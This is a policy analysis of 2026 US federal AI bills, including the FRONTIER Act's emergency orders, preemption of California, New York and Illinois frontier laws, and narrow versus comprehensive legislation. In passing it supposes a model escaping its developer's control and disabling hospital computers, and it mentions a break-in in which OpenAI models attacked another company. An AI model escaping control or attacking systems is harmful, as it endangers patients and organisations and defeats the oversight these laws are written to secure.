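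The expertise argument is weaker for the FRONTIER Act than it first appears. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security before making a finding, but the secretary appoints that official and can overrule them. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing little to establish that office. If the secretary has published relevant testing methods, a final order must include an assessment that applies them, which is a useful safeguard. Private assessors could also supply expertise, since they would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

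### Orders against one company

If an administration had the power to block models, it could use that power against a company it disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, arguing in part that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. A federal judge then paused the designation, Axios' *AI+ Government* reports.

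Although the dispute concerned the government's suppliers rather than the public release of a model, it shows how hard it can be to separate a security judgment from a political quarrel.

The export controls on two Anthropic models, in force from June 12 to June 30, 2026, came closer to a release-blocking order. Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews expressly did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The Commerce Department instead used its export powers and had given no official explanation by June 18, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*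 (2026). Lau and colleagues report Trahan's complaint that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to new models.

A statute could limit a power the government already uses. LawAI, a legal research group, made this argument for the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, and called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. But an administration could give a different reason for restricting a model, such as keeping it away from foreign users, and argue that the Act's limit did not apply.

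The FRONTIER Act also would not have guaranteed Anthropic a court hearing in June. The controls lasted 18 days, and the bill allows 45 days for a provisional order, which a court generally could not review until a final order followed. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional, but the exception might not cover a company's claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish it for its opinions. Courts read limits on constitutional claims narrowly, so a judge might hear the case anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by letting developers bring retaliation claims as soon as they receive an order.

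## Whether federal law would displace state AI laws

States have passed the only American laws written to limit catastrophic risks from frontier models. A federal bill could add to those laws or override them, and the choice affects who will vote for it. Some Republicans want a national law largely to stop states from writing their own, while many Democrats refuse to give up state protections in exchange for a weak federal rule.

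### Floors, ceilings and implied conflicts

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. A court may also find implied preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal regulation of the subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room.

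An express clause can create a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more. Federal law on medical devices works more like a ceiling, because it bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that one of its models has escaped its control and disabled a hospital's computers, injuring several patients. The immediate danger has passed. California requires the developer to report the incident to the state within 15 days, by June 16. Suppose also that a new federal law allows 30 days, until July 1, as Mark Warner's September bill would for ordinary incidents.

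If the federal law has no preemption clause, the developer can obey both laws by filing one report in June and another by July 1. It could still argue that Congress chose 30 days to let companies investigate first, and that California's deadline obstructs that purpose. A similar argument succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Federal rules had let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Supreme Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would undermine that choice. The developer's argument seems weaker because the company can send California a short early report and keep investigating.

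If federal law sets a floor, California can keep its 15-day rule because it is stricter. In a state that allowed 45 days, the developer would still have to report to the federal government within 30. If federal law sets a ceiling, the developer can ignore California's June 16 deadline, and the state may not hear about the incident until July, if federal officials pass on the report.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

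California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

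New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

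Illinois's SB 315 is a relatively strong law, according to Semafor, and Anthropic supports it. Under the state's default rule for new acts, it would likely take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law.

These laws conflict less than critics of a "patchwork" usually suggest. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer can then meet California's reporting requirement by following that law. This would avoid duplicate reports without preemption, but it covers only incident reporting and depends on the state's cooperation.

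### From the moratorium to the June draft

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Ted Cruz led the effort to enact it, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after a deal with Marsha Blackburn on a five-year version collapsed.

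Republicans then considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 18, Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the defense bill attempt also failed.

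Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Agencies had until March 11 to carry out several related tasks, but Jung (2026) found that only the Justice Department met the deadline.

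An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The president can tell government lawyers to sue, but they have to show that the state law conflicts with the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress authorized. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the president's order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority. By then Colorado had replaced the act with a milder one, before any court ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

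Political pressure may therefore be more effective than the legal theory. In February, Broadband Breakfast reports, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the state's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Its framework described AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, states also could not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. They could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, make zoning decisions about data centers, and regulate their own use of AI.

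Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first detailed bipartisan text, a House discussion draft, on June 4. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Critics objected that this did not meaningfully differ from eliminating them, according to Tech Times. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, a subject well outside catastrophic risk.

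On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were concerned partly about the boundary between developing a model and deploying it. A company could describe almost any safety rule as a rule about development, since complying might require the company to change how it trains the model.

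### What the current proposals would block

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the draft, has a narrower clause. Section 9(b), in the bill text on Rep. Trahan's House website, would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Another subsection preserves generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

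Section 9 of the introduced bill has no expiry date, so it would block state laws until Congress changed it. At a December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That three-year limit was in the June draft, which would have blocked more state laws than the introduced bill.

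The three-senator draft appears to limit preemption by the kind of harm, whereas Section 9(b) limits it by the kind of duty. An aide told Reuters that the draft would block state enforcement only on certain risks, such as biological weapons. Section 9(b) covers more risks, but the Senate draft could block more state enforcement on biological weapons.

The table shows how the three proposals would affect some possible state rules. The entries for the Senate draft are tentative because they are based on the aide's description.

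| State rule | June House draft | Section 9(b) | Three-senator draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a plan for biological-weapon risks | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| Developers must report a model's escape within 15 days | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Depends on whether it covers loss of control |
| No developer may release a model that helps users make a pathogen | Unclear, since the rule concerns release | Probably allowed | Probably blocked |
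| Developers must publish a summary of their training data | Blocked for three years | Allowed if unrelated to catastrophic risk | Probably allowed |
| Injured people can sue under ordinary negligence law | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

Section 9(b) would apparently let a state ban the release of a dangerous model, because a ban is not a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. But the state apparently could not require the developer to publish the test results that showed the danger. It also could not require a permit before release, because the audit provision covers "approval as a condition of" release. A developer would probably argue that even a ban obstructs the federal scheme, which lets companies release models unless the commerce secretary intervenes, and a court might agree.

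The word "new" is also ambiguous. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A developer could reply that "new" means any duty beyond those in the federal act. The clause bans *enforcing* state laws as well as adopting them, which supports the developer's reading, since a state can only enforce a law it already has. Congress could settle the question by deleting the word or naming a cutoff date.

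### Why the width of the field matters

The FRONTIER Act would displace some state incident-reporting rules without replacing them, which could leave people with less protection even if the federal rule is strong. The federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers and critical safety incidents, but the preemption clause applies to anyone who builds or trains an AI model and covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model".

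Suppose a small company trains a model to control warehouse robots, a safety feature fails and the robots injure eight workers. Training the model took far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the company would not have to report the failure under the FRONTIER Act. Yet the state could not pass an AI law requiring the company to report it as the model's developer. The state could still require the warehouse to report the injuries under workplace law, but that report might not explain what went wrong with the model.

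Unlike the part of the clause on incident reports, the part on disclosure refers to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. States could therefore probably require safety disclosures about smaller models. Congress could set the same limit for incident reports by confining that part to incidents that developers must report under federal law.

A weak federal rule does much less harm if it displaces state law only on a narrow subject. If Congress required developers only to publish a one-page annual safety statement, and blocked only state rules about the statement's contents, states could still require audits, testing and prompt incident reports. The same federal rule would do serious harm if it displaced every state law on AI development.

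Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI made a similar judgment about the June draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he praised its safety rules but called the draft "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so much state law. He later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Besides narrowing the preemption clause, the new bill improved on the draft by shortening the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and adding emergency orders.

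State duties could also lapse before their federal replacements begin. If the FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, the preemption clause would presumably take effect that day. The under secretary would have until August 28 to set up the incident reporting system, and large developers would have until at least March 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks. For up to a year, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement even though no federal requirement was in effect. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

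A lawsuit could create a longer gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps as compelled speech, the preemption clause could remain in force without them. To prevent this, Congress would need to state that the preemption ends if the corresponding federal duty does. The post blames the lack of a severability clause, which would state whether the rest of the act stands when one part is struck down, but an ordinary one would not help because courts usually presume that the rest stands.

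Even then, states might have another defense under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that preemption must rest on a federal law that regulates private parties, not one that only gives orders to states. A preemption clause would be more vulnerable to that objection without the federal duties that accompany it. Developers could answer that the clause gives them a federal right to be free of state rules.

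In return, the FRONTIER Act would allow a state attorney general to sign up for incident reports and to sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day under the act's reporting rules. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. States could therefore help enforce the federal standard but not raise it, and an administration could take over a case that a state wanted to pursue more aggressively.

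### Trahan's proposed floor

On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace Section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep more protective ones in force. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. The full text is not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

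If the federal law sets only a minimum standard, the range of subjects it covers matters much less, because states can fill any gaps. But someone has to decide which state laws are "more protective". If the revised bill keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, California's 15-day deadline is plainly weaker. However, California's report goes to a different government office, and state officials might need it to warn hospitals or utilities, so one could still reasonably call the state rule more protective. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by preserving any additional state duty that a developer can obey along with the federal one.

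A floor would also give large states considerable national influence. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so if California required a stronger safeguard against biological misuse, the developer would probably add it nationwide. Supporters can see this as a way to improve protections without waiting for Congress, but companies that want a single national rule see it as the main problem with a floor.

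### Who wants which kind of preemption

Cruz and the technology companies object to conflicting state laws, and some conflicts are real. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He said inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. These are better arguments for preempting general AI laws than for preempting frontier safety laws, which put their heaviest duties on very large companies and so far resemble one another.

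CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the benefit depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These cover many subjects, and only a few concern catastrophic risk, so the estimate is of little use for judging what companies would save if Congress displaced only the frontier AI laws.

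Cruz seems to have changed his position on overriding state AI laws considerably. The moratorium he championed in 2025 would have suspended most of them without putting a federal safety standard in their place. The three-senator draft would reportedly override state law on fewer subjects and give the federal government real oversight of those subjects. That trade is more attractive to a Democrat who distrusted the moratorium, provided the federal duties are strong enough.

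Maria Cantwell has resisted giving up state protections for a weak federal standard. She worked with Blackburn on the amendment that removed the moratorium, and her October framework would make testing and audits mandatory under federal law. When Semafor asked her in June whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, she replied "It's June" and said Democrats had been "willing to talk" before Trump's order on voluntary model reviews. Butler of EPIC told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules of implied preemption.

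Some Republicans defend state power even when their own party controls the White House. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" and says that three years without new state rules is "a lifetime in AI". Opposing the administration has not obviously hurt him politically. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to what the three-senator draft proposes. He mainly objects to broader preemption that would reach children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

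OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build national rules from existing state laws, including the Illinois one. Semafor described this as a notable departure from earlier Republican attempts at preemption. Companies would have less reason to object that the national rules were unworkable, because they already have to meet similar duties under state law. Congress could also use what states have learned. But copying today's state laws into federal law would not settle whether states could strengthen their rules later. If federal law set only a minimum, Illinois could respond to a new danger in 2028 by adding a duty, but if federal law barred states from going further, Illinois would have to persuade Congress to add it.

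## A narrow catastrophic-risk bill or a comprehensive federal law

The three-senator draft is a narrow bill that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier models, which is partly why it would override less state law than earlier Republican proposals. Many Democrats and the White House, for different reasons, want comprehensive legislation that also covers subjects such as children, jobs and data centers.

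How many subjects a bill covers is a separate question from how strict it is. A law on one subject can require a license, and a law on seven can consist mostly of encouragement. Four proposals illustrate the combinations:

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few subjects | A 2026 bill from Todd Young (R-Indiana) to write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary tests | The 2024 framework from Mitt Romney's group: a license before any frontier model's release |
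| Many subjects | The White House framework of March 2026: seven subjects and no new regulator | The 2023 framework from Blumenthal and Hawley: licensing, liability, export limits and consumer protection |

In September 2025, Cruz announced a framework with five pillars and a "light-touch regulatory strategy", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The draft he negotiated in 2026 covers far fewer subjects but would reportedly let the government audit developers and block releases.

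### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023. An independent body would license and audit companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) lists other parts, including liability for privacy violations and deepfakes, limits on exports to adversaries, and protections for children. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* adds that injured people could sue. AI companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

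Blumenthal called the framework the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators do not appear to have turned the whole framework into a single bill, but parts of it returned in separate bills in 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require testing, and the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin, deals with liability.

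In April 2024 Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) kept the idea of a license and dropped most of the other subjects. Their text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), concerns only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations that are either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields. The framework was a proposal, on which the senators invited comments until May 17, although AGORA labels it as enacted.

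The framework would have applied at three stages. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have had to report big customers and verify their identities. Developers would have had to notify the government before a training run, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft. They would also have needed a license before release, and the examiners could have considered only those four threats. A license might have allowed open release of a low-risk model but restricted a riskier one to vetted customers.

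This was stricter in one respect than the three-senator draft as Reuters described it. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, while the draft would apparently let the model go on sale unless the government stepped in.

The four senators left out other subjects because Congress "must prioritize AI's potential national security implications", according to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praises the proposal but objects that it addresses misuse and not the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them mean well. The Hugging Face break-in has since strengthened that objection, because OpenAI had not meant its models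 to attack another company.

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024), a bill based on the framework. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The sponsors added radiological threats to the list, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and a ban on deploying risky models. The bill lapsed 15 days later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired, so its failure is poor evidence of whether a narrow, strict bill can win votes.

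Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, took a broader approach. In May 2024, a bipartisan working group he formed published a roadmap on subjects from elections to copyright. It recommended that yearly spending on non-defense AI reach at least $32 billion, though a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by WFTV gives that figure as a three-year total. The roadmap contained few binding rules and left the committees to write them. After the 2026 election, Senator John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything."

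### The comprehensive proposals of 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers children, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce and state law. It asks Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, and to let the courts decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted works. In its one passage on frontier models, it asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies understand what the models can do and plan for any dangers.

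The framework is firmer on other subjects. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. New data centers would not be allowed to raise households' electricity bills. The framework is very light on the companies that train frontier models, but calling all of it light is a little misleading. Warner said it takes some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

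Warner published his own plan in July. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) collects six bills:

- The Secure AI Development Act would require the National Security Agency to test frontier models before release.
- The SAFE AI Act would have NIST work out how to test whether a model can produce sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Federal agencies could not buy models that had not passed.
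- The AI AGENT Act would give AI agents access to large online platforms and require them to act in their users' interest.
- The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would make data centers report their use of energy and water, and would tie a tax break to high environmental standards.
- The National Workforce Transition Fund Act would pay for retraining and other help for workers.
- The PHD Talent Act would fund faster doctoral programs in critical technologies.

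Only the first is mainly about catastrophic risk. The bills on data centers and workers also conflict. Both would change bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct much or all of the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. The data center bill would allow the deduction only for centers with a gold or platinum environmental rating. The workforce bill would suspend it for five years for property inside AI data centers and spend the added tax revenue on workers. If Congress passed both as described, companies would have much less reason to earn the rating during those five years. Warner could fix this easily, but such conflicts become more common as a package grows.

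Cantwell's October framework proposes strict rules for frontier models and covers many other subjects. Besides the audits and incident reports, it includes special standards for open-source models and legal accountability for foreseeable harm. People could challenge an AI-influenced decision about a job, a loan or medical care and have a qualified person review it, IANS reports. AI companies would support worker training, and the United States would set up an emergency channel with China modeled on the Cold War hotline. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide said that the framework might become more than one bill and that penalties could be civil or criminal.

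In November Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. Schumer has not published a bill. Senate Democrats reelected him as their leader on December 1, so he will control the Senate's schedule from January.

### The case for a narrow bill

Supporters of a narrow bill can argue that Republicans and Democrats agree more about preventing mass death than about other AI questions, so a bill on that alone has the best chance of reaching 60 votes. It also needs cooperation from fewer committees. Congress can extend the law once officials have some experience with it.

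Leaders in both parties want a law on catastrophic risk. Cruz, who opposed Warner's bill in September, said after the election that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". But Congress seems to agree even more about protecting children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement at Markup of Kids Online Safety Bills*. No catastrophic-risk bill appears to have had a recorded floor vote in either chamber. Even so, agreement in the Senate was not enough to make the children's bill law, and two years later it was back in committee with 74 cosponsors.

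Senators who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about how to respond. Warner favors a narrow law as a first step. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he said that the only thing Congress could do in the short term was "a set of safety protocols". Yet he would not endorse the three-senator draft, because he thought too much of it dealt with reporting after an incident. His objection is hard to reconcile with Reuters' other stories, which say the draft includes government auditors and a power to block releases. He may have seen a different version, or thought those powers too weak to matter.

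Senators negotiating the draft ran into the same problem. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that they disagreed about "how far to go" on safety. Limiting a bill to catastrophic risk removes arguments about copyright or job losses, but senators still have to decide how strict it should be.

A broad bill is harder to get through committee than a narrow one, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The Senate usually refers a bill to one committee, chosen by its main subject, so even a large package could go to Commerce alone. The leaders of other committees may still object to losing control of their subjects. Warner's six bills would concern the senators responsible for taxes, intelligence, labor and the courts as well as commerce. Lau and colleagues report that some House committee leaders have lobbied against a proposed select panel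 on AI to protect their jurisdiction. A narrow bill avoids much of this conflict but not all of it. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and a bill that relies on the National Security Agency will interest the intelligence committees however few subjects it covers.

The weakest of the three claims is that Congress can extend a small law later. Congress sometimes does, but often slowly and after a disaster, so a law meant to prevent catastrophes should not depend on being extended later. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, for example, banned adulterated and mislabeled medicines but did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement in 1938, a year after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people.

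Congress could write a deadline into the law to make itself revisit the subject. If the clause that blocks state laws expired after three years, for example, AI companies would have a strong reason to ask Congress for a new law before then. The deadline would guarantee a debate, but it might not lead to a stronger law, because the companies might ask only for an extension of the clause.

A narrow law can also be a bad compromise, for example if it blocks state rules on biological weapons and the federal duty of care turns out to be weak.

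The political objection to a narrow law is that it leaves out harms voters already feel. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in how they voted. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. A catastrophic-risk law would do nothing about data centers' water use or their effect on electricity bills. But the poll question combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't show which worried voters more. AP reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which a narrow law could address directly.

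### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests

Another worry is that Congress might pass one narrow law and then lose interest. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow law sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar that deals partly with AI, provides some evidence. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that requirement.

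The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19. A bill that lapses can therefore become law within about four months of being reintroduced if nobody influential opposes it.

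Senators kept working on the subject afterward. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. In March Warner said Congress needed to do more about such images, and he included the SAFE AI Act in his July plan. This is a fairly good reason to doubt that one narrow law stops work on a subject, though a law that seemed to settle AI safety might have a different effect from one that left obvious gaps.

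The act's easy passage is much weaker evidence that a catastrophic-risk bill could pass. The harm it addressed had victims who could testify, often teenage girls, while a catastrophic-risk bill is mostly about disasters that have not happened. The act put duties on people who post images and on platforms, but almost none on the companies that train models. It used an existing agency and did not make companies wait for the government before releasing a product. It also had no clause overriding state law, so it avoided the dispute over preemption.

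The president's support also made a large difference to the Take It Down Act. The White House framework calls the act a key initiative of First Lady Melania Trump, whereas Trump has suggested that existing powers over AI companies are enough. Cruz and Klobuchar have shown that they can write a technology law together and get it passed, but they would probably have much less help from the White House on a catastrophic-risk bill.

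Even a narrow or light bill can be hard to pass. Cantwell and Young's Future of AI Innovation Act dealt mainly with voluntary testing and research and had broad industry support. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, and its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, but it was left out, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The two senators reintroduced it in February 2026.

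### The case for a package

A comprehensive bill gives its sponsors more to trade. A senator who cares little about frontier models may vote for rules on them in return for protections for children or help with electricity bills. If a frontier bill has 55 votes, five short of cloture, adding protections for children might win eight senators and lose two, raising the total to 61. Adding copyright rules might then win three and lose six, lowering it to 58. The bill could pass with the protections for children but not with both additions, and its sponsors may not know these numbers in advance.

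Copyright has already divided Republicans. Marsha Blackburn released a broad draft on March 18, two days before the White House framework. According to Alston & Bird, her draft generally follows the administration's priorities but differs on copyright and AI developers' liability, and it would repeal Section 230. The White House wants Congress to leave the main copyright question to the courts, so a package would need a compromise on that point to satisfy both Blackburn and the administration.

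Adding a subject that a group cares about may not win its support either. The House discussion draft of June 2026 ran to nearly 270 pages, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It included rules for frontier developers, workforce provisions, penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials, and plans to measure AI use through federal surveys. But Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the draft because it would have limited state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She said she would welcome a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI. Removing the provision that limited state laws might have done more to win her support than adding provisions on other subjects.

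The Cato Institute, which favors light regulation, liked the plans in Cantwell's framework for defensive AI and for protecting state and local computer systems. It opposed making companies pay for apprenticeships, and it expected the rules on children and on decisions about jobs or loans to violate free speech. A narrower framework would have avoided those objections but probably would not have won Cato's support, because Cato also warned that audits before release could become an "FDA for AI".

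A package has a clearer advantage with a reluctant president. The Constitution requires the president to sign or veto a whole bill, so Trump could not accept its protections for children and reject its rules for frontier models. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House framework, though he thought it might be hard to do that and satisfy their own voters. In an early sign that talks were possible, Cantwell said a week after the framework came out that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026).

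Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all support a bill, they need only four Republican senators for cloture. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, assuming every member votes. The larger number needed for an override is a strong reason to include provisions Trump wants, such as limits on state laws, but those are also the most likely to drive Democrats away. If he vetoed the package anyway, its protections for children would fail along with the frontier rules.

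Congress could instead pass a comprehensive agenda in pieces, as Cantwell's aide suggested and as Warner's six bills would allow. The Senate already handles data center permitting and children's use of chatbots in separate bills. But separate bills make trades harder to enforce, because a senator who votes for frontier rules in March cannot be sure that the children's bill will get a vote in June. Schumer could schedule both votes together, but the House could still pass only one of the bills, or Trump could veto one.

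## How the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks were conducted

The three-senator draft grew out of Thune and Klobuchar's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, a bill with a different target. It would have regulated AI systems mainly according to how organizations used them, and only slightly according to the capability of the underlying model.

### The bill of 2023

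The original bill had two main tiers of AI systems. "High-impact" systems were built to make decisions that significantly affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. "Critical-impact" systems were used for significant decisions in criminal justice, in running critical infrastructure, or in collecting biometric data without consent. Systems in both tiers also had to pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

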